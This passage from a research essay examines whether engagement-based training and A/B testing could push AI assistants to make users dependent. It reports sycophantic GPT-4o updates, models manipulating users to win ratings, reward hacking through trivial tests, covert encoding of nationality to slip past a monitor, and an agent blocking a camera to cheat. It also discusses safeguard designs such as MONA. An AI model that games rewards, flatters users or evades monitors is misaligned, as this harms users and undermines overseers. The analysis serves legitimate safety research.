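These failures count against the idea that training leads directly to whatever behavior would raise long-term use. At Meta, it first produced farewells, flattery and too many emojis. But the team noticed version 12's problems partly because engagement fell. If a model had learned to make users dependent, engagement might have risen, and the same checks would have given the team no reason to intervene.

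In one of their smaller experiments, they removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages. A behaviour can therefore become more common during reinforcement learning without being rewarded. Likewise, if users became more dependent on a chatbot after training, that alone would not show that the reward caused it.

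### Chai's longer conversations

The idea of optimising a chatbot for retention predates both Meta projects. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the companion app Chai did this with a 6-billion-parameter model. For each message, the chatbot generated four possible replies, and a reward model selected which one to send. The chatbot itself did not learn from the rewards, so this was not full reinforcement learning.

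The team tried three things for the reward model to predict, and compared each with a chatbot that had no reward model. They followed new users for thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

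In other tests, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer. Chai thus greatly increased retention by rewarding only what users did next, without having to link one reply to a visit a month later.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, and avoiding replies that users wanted to replace improved it twice as much. This suggests that many users returned because the replies were better, not mainly because conversations were longer. The study didn't measure whether users were lonelier or less able to cope without the app.

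Rewarding longer conversations could also favour worse behaviour. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely to start talking about love. But a reward model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue would learn from these correlations, whatever their cause.

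Williams and colleagues point out that Chai's app was involved in one of the best-known cases of a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to harm himself. The man died by suicide. They suggest that optimising for engagement could have contributed, but this is conjecture, since nobody has published evidence about how the reward model affected his conversations.

Return visits are also a target for Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *SAGE* (2026) describes an automated method for improving Ash's standing instructions. Clinicians review up to three candidate versions at a time, and safety and sycophancy tests exclude those that do worse. The main measure for choosing among the rest is whether users return the next day. The paper defends this measure partly on the grounds that people who use Ash more improve more on a depression questionnaire. Ash may be helping them,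 but people who are already recovering may also find it easier to keep up a routine. As at Chai, the method doesn't change the model's weights.

### From gaming a rating to building dependence

No published experiment appears to have shown a language model learning to make its users dependent over months because dependence raised its reward. Three studies each cover part of that process. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn harmful ways to raise its rating, and can learn to single out overdependent users. Han and colleagues found a milder form of gaming with real people. Irvine and colleagues showed that choosing replies by users' immediate reactions can bring more of them back a month later. None of the studies measured how people managed once the system was gone.

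Gaming a rating is also different from making a user dependent. Williams and colleagues use the word "gaming" because their models mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to someone's values. Dependence is one of these lasting changes, and most of the reward for creating it would come in later sessions, but the language model training runs described here each worked within a single conversation.

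A test with simulated users would now be feasible. Their skills would need to improve with practice and fade without it, and they would have to decide each week whether to return to the assistant. Researchers could train one assistant with a reward based on return visits and another with a reward that didn't depend on them, then compare how well the simulated users did without help. The result would still depend on the rules for how users learn and when they return, as it did with the polarised news readers. With real people, the experiment would take months, and deliberately training a system that might harm them would be hard to justify.

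The size of the models adds further uncertainty. Williams and colleagues used models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and Meta's had 70 billion. Today's strongest models could probably infer more about a user from fewer clues, which would make targeting easier. They may also have more thorough safety training. That training worked against the reward in the therapy conversations, because it discourages models from recommending heroin. But it would do much less to stop a model from doing a user's accounts, even if this made the user dependent.

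## Selection by product tests and return rates

A company can select a chatbot for what its users do over months, even if it trains the chatbot only on single replies. It can train several versions this way, give each to a different group of users, and release the one whose users come back most. This slower selection process around ordinary training, called an outer loop, could make the fourth premise true even if long-horizon training is too unstable to find the strategy.

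### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used small experiments to show how an outer loop can change what a system learns. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for any change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions. It can also make its audience easier to predict, by changing people's interests or driving away those it predicts badly. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a predicted collision doesn't happen because the warning made the driver brake.

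Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. They call it "revealed" if a given learner, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and "pursued" if the learner does it. An incentive is "hidden" if it is present but not revealed.

Suppose a company judges the café owner's assistant by yearly renewals but trains it only on tonight's thumbs-up. If owners who can't do their own accounts renew more often, the renewal measure creates an incentive to keep them dependent, but the training hides it. A change in the learning method could reveal that incentive, even if the company still judged the assistant by renewals.

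### Two tests for short-sighted learners

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error on both. Each number averages zero, so predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss in any single round. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is 0 in the next round.

If both numbers have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average loss of 2 per round, 1 for each number. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current round's loss and removes 1 from the next round's. A learner that always did this would have an average loss of about 1.25 per round after the first. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current round's loss, which pushes the second prediction back towards 0, so the learner never reaches this lower average.

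The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting gives it 0.5 more reward in the current round and 1 less in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating yields more discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, but the researchers set γ to 0, so a short-sighted agent should defect. They want the incentive to cooperate to stay hidden from the agent, because cooperating gives up reward now to change the agent's later circumstances. The spreadsheet assistant did the same when it withheld explanations.

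Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. When populations were large and comparisons frequent, the learners often failed the tests, even though each one still trained only on its current reward.

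In the game, for example, a few agents may cooperate by chance while the rest defect. Each agent's past moves affect its own later payoffs, so agents that keep cooperating earn 0 and those that keep defecting earn −0.5. The outer loop then copies the cooperators. An agent that switches to defecting gains 0.5 once and may also be copied, but its advantage disappears in the next round. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually good cooperator, and more frequent comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

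The outer loop's longer time horizon is part of the explanation. Cooperation appeared when the researchers replaced that loop with one that added up reward over several rounds, but not when the replacement counted only one round. However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared agents after every round. This is likely because an agent that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the previous one, so cooperation is correlated with higher reward even within a single round.

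This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 settled into cooperating most of the time, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting position and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without those, it always learned to defect.

### A recommender with a drifting audience

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and articles on ten topics. Showing a topic to a type of user always increased that type's interest in it, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to visit. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would choose. The researchers ran 20 of these networks, with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps.

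The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection can increase it. Drift was greater with the outer loop than with ordinary training among learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent, but smaller among less accurate ones. Apparently only fairly strong learners could benefit from changing their audience.

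The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy, who may be a competitor. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

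Swapping did not work for the recommender. Unlike the copies of the game, which differ only in the last move, the copies of the audience drift apart, so recommendations that suit one audience may not suit another. Swapping made it harder for the ordinary learners to learn and did not noticeably reduce the drift when the outer loop was running.

Real users differ from the start, so rotating them between assistants would probably run into the same difficulty. Rotation would also deny assistants credit for help whose benefits come later. An assistant that spent January teaching the café owner to read a balance sheet would hand her over before the lessons helped her.

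### From population-based training to A/B tests

An A/B test resembles one round of population-based training because the company keeps whichever version does better. This comparison is an inference from the theory, as Krueger and colleagues did not study product tests. No company appears to have published an experiment on whether its tests select for dependence.

Suppose a company trains two versions of the café owner's assistant on the thumbs-up owners give the same night, and the second version happens to explain slightly less. The company gives each version to 100,000 owners for a month. In the last week, 40 per cent of owners with the first version open the app, compared with 41 per cent of owners with the second. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, so the company can be confident that the second version brings more owners back, and releases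 it.

The test credits the whole version with everything its users did, so nobody has to work out which reply caused which visit. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem that makes long-horizon training hard. Even a company that counted visits on only one day could still reward dependence if the users it counted had already spent a month with that version, just as cooperation spread when the outer loop used a single round.

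However, a test can only choose among versions that already exist. The blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares such tests to evolution because only updates that improve retention survive, and suggests that a model might come to teach users less in each session so that they return more often. It also notes that each test supplies only one bit of information, whether to release the update, so its author doubted in late 2025 that the process had done much to shape models so far, but expected it to matter more after OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software.

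The length of the test also limits which effects on users can influence selection. Meta's week-long tests of its AI characters could select for flattery or curiosity hooks at the end of a conversation, but hardly for a loss of skill that takes a year. Chai followed its users for thirty days, which is long enough for some habits to form.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a product test favouring a bad version is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two published accounts of the update, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

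The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), contains most of what the company has confirmed. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process. It decided to trust the users' response, completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

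OpenAI's account lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not mention return rates. Those appear in Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B tests preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users.

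If the employees are right, users returned more often to a version that the company's own specialists distrusted. The flattery arose in training, before these tests, and the thumbs signal probably caused much of it by rewarding individual replies, much as simulated ratings taught smaller models to manipulate gameable users. The test results did not lead OpenAI to reject the version and may have counted in its favour. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have chosen differently without the return data, since users also preferred HH's replies in direct comparisons.

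The episode provides even less evidence about dependence. HH was the default for only a few days, and nobody published a measure of how its users managed without it. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users also disliked it immediately, and their complaints helped get it withdrawn. Flattery is easy to notice and mock, but users would have had less to complain about if the winning version had just explained less.

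OpenAI went back to the previous version, a late-March update called GG, but this did not remove the problem entirely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted GG among the sycophantic updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often the chatbot was the cause, but they show a weakness of return rates, which count a person who comes back every day in a delusional state the same as one who comes back for help with a spreadsheet.

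User feedback had influenced GPT-4o well before April. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported that OpenAI trained the model using data distilled from users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. The article also reported that versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning but were popular with users. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

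### Return rates as a company metric

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Returning is some evidence of usefulness, but it can also reflect lost ability, as with the café owner's Sunday visits.

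Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Journal, reports that Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in December.

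A goal for daily users affects which updates managers are willing to release, although it is not a reward in training and a company can meet it by making a better product. OpenAI first responded to the April episode by planning to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Like other long-term rewards, that should discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it could strengthen an incentive to make them dependent.

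### Company policy or learning?

One could object that people made all these choices. OpenAI's managers had favourable metrics and a warning from their own specialists, and they gave the metrics more weight. On this view, the cause was corporate policy, and attributing the release to an optimisation process excuses the people responsible.

The objection is largely right for HH, and the remedy was a change of policy. OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In 2026 it also withdrew GPT-4o altogether, although the model had contributed to large increases in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

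But people also write the rule that population-based training follows, and the process still finds strategies they never thought of. It matters more whether the people applying the rule know what they are selecting. The managers who released HH had heard that it was too eager to please. If the specialists tested the accounting assistant that explains slightly less, they might have nothing to report, because every reply would look helpful. Managers who always released the version with the higher return rate could then make users more dependent without anyone deciding to do so, though the managers would still be responsible for the rule.

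### When users defend a model

Dependence can also affect which models companies retire. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. The model would not need to plan this. If companies keep the models that users are most attached to, that attachment protects a model from replacement whether or not the attachment is good for anyone.

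Some of the protest fits this account. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days in August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of Reddit forums for ChatGPT and Replika. In the ChatGPT forum, the share of negative posts rose from 20 per cent in the month before the change to 33 per cent in the month after.

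Users had other reasons too. Lai found that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could give two reasons. People who simply found GPT-4o a good tool might give much the same reasons.

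The posts also come from a small, vocal group, and Lai's come from only 381 accounts. Neither Lai nor Wu followed users to see how they managed later.

The protection did not last, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, a share that Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. In internal meetings, officials also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business customers kept access through custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

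Attachment therefore seems to have delayed the replacement by about six months. The campaign has lasted longer. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes supporters asking OpenAI in October 2026 to release the model's weights so that they could keep it without the company having to run it. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users also protested in November 2026 when OpenAI set a retirement date for that model. Some of the anger over GPT-4o may therefore have been an ordinary reaction to losing a familiar product.

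The protests probably had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the option to make ChatGPT warmer. Many users may be better off as a result, but it also means that a model's most attached users can influence the design of its successors after the company has retired it.

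## Reward designs that remove the incentive to influence users

The fifth premise is that nothing in the reward or the training makes it a losing strategy to make users dependent. Developers could try to make this premise false by designing the reward so that a system gains nothing from changing its users. Researchers have proposed several such designs, mostly to protect people's preferences rather than their skills. The example of the café owner's assistant can show how well these designs would work against dependence.

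### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. Users' political opinions are an example. A developer may not know which opinions users should hold, or may think it wrong to rank them, and would prefer a system with no incentive to influence them. The café owner's bookkeeping skill arguably qualifies too, because the developer can't easily measure it and because how much of it the owner should have depends on what she wants.

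A small causal influence diagram for her assistant has two paths:

A → S → R

A → Z → R

A is the assistant's reply, S is whether tonight's accounts get done, Z is her skill and R is the reward, which depends on her visits. The second path can give the assistant an incentive to control her skill, so a path-specific objective ignores the arrow from A to Z when it calculates the reward. The reply still affects her skill in reality, but training scores it as if her skill had developed the way it would have after some default action, written ā:

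ordinary score of a = R(S after a, Z after a)

path-specific score of a = R(S after a, Z after ā)

This would fix the problem in the earlier spreadsheet example, in which a visit earned 1.0 with an explanation and 0.7 without one, but explaining cut the return rate from 90 to 50 per cent. If the default is to withhold explanations, the calculation assumes that the user returns in 90 per cent of weeks whatever the assistant does, so a later week is worth 0.90 with explanations and 0.63 without. If the default is to explain, the figures are 0.50 and 0.35. Explaining therefore earns more under either default, at every horizon.

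The developer has to estimate how the delicate state would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or holding it at its present value. They also point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so the developer needs a simulator or further assumptions. In the café owner's case, the developer needs a model of how often she would have opened the app if her skill level were different.

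In the simplest demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent that scores its actions as if the person had stayed on the path goes the long way and collects 1.

The researchers then gave the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then deliberately took the short path. They consider this flexibility usually desirable, because the agent adapts to circumstances it had no incentive to create. It is less desirable when the circumstance is dependence, because if the café owner had become dependent on an earlier assistant, a path-specific objective would not stop the new one from exploiting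 that.

### No incentive to harm is not a reason to protect

In the original café example, the assistant earned a return of 10 by always doing the accounts and about 4.1 by teaching the owner, who then cancelled. If the calculation holds her skill at its present level, both policies earn 10, because the imagined owner never learns enough to leave. This removes the incentive to keep her dependent, but it gives the assistant no reason to teach her. If the developer adds even a small reward for a thumbs up, and she prefers finished accounts after a long day, training will favour doing them for her.

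Her failure to learn adds nothing to the reward, so this isn't cultivated dependence under the earlier definition, but she ends up just as unable to do her own accounts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. Skill is probably much less stable, because it can stagnate whenever something else does the work, whatever the reason.

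Their second experiment shows the same weakness. They reused the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the service as a legitimate target. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, while context swapping eventually led to more drift. But interests drifted under every method, even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender also speeds up the drift because it shows people the same topics more often.

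Treating loyalty as legitimate is reasonable if people stay because the service is good. But a café owner who keeps returning because she can't manage alone also looks loyal, so a developer worried about dependence would have to distinguish between these two reasons for returning.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA*, which an earlier section introduced as a case for short horizons, doesn't require the developer to list what is delicate. In state s, MONA chooses the action a that maximises

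rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens next. In practice, the developer cuts each recorded interaction into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains on each step as if it were a complete episode. Later rewards therefore never strengthen earlier actions.

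Suppose the café owner's thumbs up is worth 1.0 on average when the assistant does her accounts and 0.8 when it gives her a lesson. An accountant who reads the replies gives 0 to the finished accounts and 0.5 to the lesson, because he expects the lesson to help her next year. The lesson's total reward is 1.3 and the finished accounts' is 1.0, so the lesson scores higher only because the accountant values her learning. Her future visits don't enter the calculation, so training can't reward the assistant for keeping her dependent.

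The paper tests the method in three settings where an early action can set up an undeserved reward later. In two of them, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial language model from Google, and each episode has two steps.

In the coding task, the model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to write trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts lists, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

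In the loan task, the model summarises an application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a decision that matches the data and −1 for one that doesn't, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA-trained model reached roughly that level. The model with ordinary training scored higher without alerting the monitor, because it learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

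The third setting is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original team's published data. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

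An AI system could cultivate dependence in the same way, by teaching users unhelpfully now and gaining extra visits later. But none of the three settings included a user who could change, so the results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for its use against dependence.

### What short-sighted training costs

Training with MONA sacrifices strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. *MONA* cites "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. A tutor trained with MONA might similarly never discover an odd but excellent way of teaching fractions.

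The loss in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. The paper proves that if the overseer's approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained system will do at least as well as that expert. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the system would find the best policy.

The paper advises against using the method on current systems. It argues that their failures do limited damage, and that developers can usually notice bad behaviour and change the reward. But it makes an exception for harms that a developer can't tolerate and doesn't trust a monitor to detect. Dependence partly fits that exception, because each reply can look helpful to a monitor.

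### When the approver is the dependent user

MONA removes the incentive to influence future rewards, but the paper's theorem shows that it leaves an incentive to influence the current approval. An assistant can get a higher reward by making the approver believe that a reply will turn out well. The method therefore doesn't prevent flattery or any other trick that works within a single step.

This is most serious if the approver is the café owner. Suppose she has relied on the assistant for two years, and after each reply the app prompts her to judge whether that reply will help her in the long run. She has little idea what doing her own accounts would be like, so she relies partly on what the assistant tells her. Training then rewards the assistant for finishing her accounts and adding a reassuring explanation. It doesn't reward the assistant for making her more trusting next month, but the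 trust she already has still affects which replies are rewarded.

A developer could use an outside approver, but the approval must not depend on real outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, unchanging copy of the model would make from it. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy's decisions reflected nationality even though it was never stated, and the cheating returned. *MONA* warns that even a prediction market could fail this way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. Likewise, experts asked which replies will lead café owners to renew might correctly favour those that teach the owners nothing.

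Carroll and colleagues show that forecasts can fully restore a long horizon to a system that optimizes only its next action. Suppose a recommender always chooses the item that a model predicts will lead to the most use over the following months. The company records what happens, updates the model and repeats this. Each update measures how well the current policy does in the long run, and choosing items with the updated model improves that policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Real predictions are less accurate and users' circumstances change, so a company may never reach that policy.

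Human experts can't read every conversation, so a developer would probably train a model to imitate their approval. Heath tried this in the grid setting with models that estimated whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating. The agent never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task, behaving as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time in the best run. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a learned approver would prevent it under full training.

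### Eight ways to score a changing person

Another approach is to choose more carefully whose preferences count toward the reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the real-time, initial and final rewards described earlier. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob and the conspiracy theories, Diana on her sofa, and Derek the would-be poet. Every objective except myopic reward has a horizon longer than two steps.

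| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converts him | Nudges her | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Nudges her | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
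| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but only policies that leave their development unchanged qualify | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, with a horizon of one step | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
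| ParetoUD | Every version, each comparing the policy with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves him alone |

No general rule in the table can both protect Bob and help Diana, because the two cases have identical numbers. Only the privileged objective can treat them differently, if the designer decides in advance to use Bob's original preferences and the preferences Diana has once she has more energy. Making that choice for every user and every kind of change would be much harder.

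The natural-shifts reward uses the same idea as one part of the earlier penalty on preference shifts. It avoids lock-in, but it doesn't help Derek, because his ambition to be a poet arose without the system's influence.

Constrained real-time reward gives the assistant no incentive to influence any of the three people, but it could be bad for the café owner. Suppose the developer requires her bookkeeping skill, among other things, to develop as it would have without the assistant. If she would never have learned bookkeeping by herself, the assistant can do her accounts forever without breaking this rule, but teaching her would break it, even though lessons could make her less dependent.

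### Unambiguous desirability

The last objective in the table allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

U_θ(π) ≥ U_θ(inaction) for every θ

where θ is any version of the person that the system could bring about, and U_θ is the total reward as that version would score it throughout. Each version compares only its own two totals, so the developer never has to weigh one version's satisfaction against another's. Inaction always passes, because it is as good as itself. To avoid choosing it needlessly, the full objective, ParetoUD, also requires that no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another.

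In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to become either. Taylor would rank staying undecided as the worst outcome, whether judging as they are now, as a cook or as a teacher. The system is therefore allowed to encourage either career, and doing nothing is no longer acceptable.

For Bob, only inaction passes. In his natural state, he scores each step of inaction at 10 and each conspiracy theory at −100. A policy that shows him k theories over H steps therefore earns 10H − 110k. That is less than the 10H he gives inaction if the policy shows even one theory, so his natural self vetoes it. Diana's numbers are the same, so her tired self vetoes every nudge.

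The café owner shows a different weakness. Suppose two versions of her score each Sunday as follows, with inaction at 0 for both:

| | Assistant does her accounts | Assistant teaches her |
|---|---|---|
| The owner now, short of time | 5 | −1 |
| The owner once she has learned | 2 | 4 |

Doing her accounts every Sunday passes, because both versions of the owner prefer it to having no assistant. If the assistant teaches her every Sunday instead, it fails, because the busy owner would rather have the evening free. The assistant could mix the two, but nothing requires it to. Unambiguous desirability rules out an assistant that is worse than having none, but it still allows one that leaves her far more dependent than she needed to be.

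Stronger disagreement would rule out both kinds of help. If the busy owner scored a lesson at −5 and her later self scored finished accounts at −5, no mixture of the two would satisfy both selves, and the assistant would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should reconsider whether to build the system when inaction is the only acceptable option. That seems too cautious for bookkeeping help, since people have long paid accountants for it without considering whether every possible future self would approve.

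### Tutors and therapists

Any ban on influence is hard to apply to tutors and therapists, because people usually go to them wanting to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps optimising for those initial preferences, it will encourage the patterns even when he might otherwise have come to question them.

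Unambiguous desirability could help or hinder a tutor, depending on how the pupil judges the lessons. If she considers only how much she will enjoy tonight, she may reject every exercise. If she also considers passing her exam in June, her present self may accept a good deal of dull practice. Whether the tutor is allowed to teach her could therefore depend on how the developer asks about her preferences.

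A more basic problem with a path-specific objective is that it can remove the incentive to help the user. Suppose the tutor's reward is the exam result and the developer marks the pupil's knowledge as delicate. The calculation then scores the exam as if the tutor had taught her nothing, so the tutor gains nothing by teaching. The developer could instead ignore only the path from her knowledge to her return visits and keep the path from her knowledge to the exam. This is mathematically possible, but the developer would need to know how much each path contributes.

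MONA handles tutors more easily, because a good teacher acting as overseer can approve an exercise because it will change the pupil. The protection it gives users then depends on the teacher's judgement. A teacher who thinks calculators have made arithmetic unnecessary would approve of a tutor giving the pupil the answers.

### Tests on large models

As of late 2026, MONA appears to be the only one of these designs that researchers have tried on a large language model, and only in the two-step coding and loan tasks. Heath returned to the grid setting rather than testing a larger model. Farquhar and colleagues used the ice-cream problem and small neural networks with a single layer of 100 units. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for small invented examples.

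Standard chatbot training already resembles two of the eight objectives, final reward and myopic reward. Neither creates an incentive to teach a user who is happy to be given the answer.

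## Reward designs that pay for what users can do alone

A system that gains nothing from a user's dependence can still leave her dependent. To give it a reason to teach, a developer can make her unaided performance part of the reward. Suppose the café owner's accounts are 95 per cent accurate when the assistant does them and 80 per cent accurate when it takes her through the steps. After a year of finished accounts she would reach 60 per cent alone, and after a year of lessons 85 per cent. If the unaided result has a weight of λ and the aided result a weight of 1 − λ, the two policies earn:

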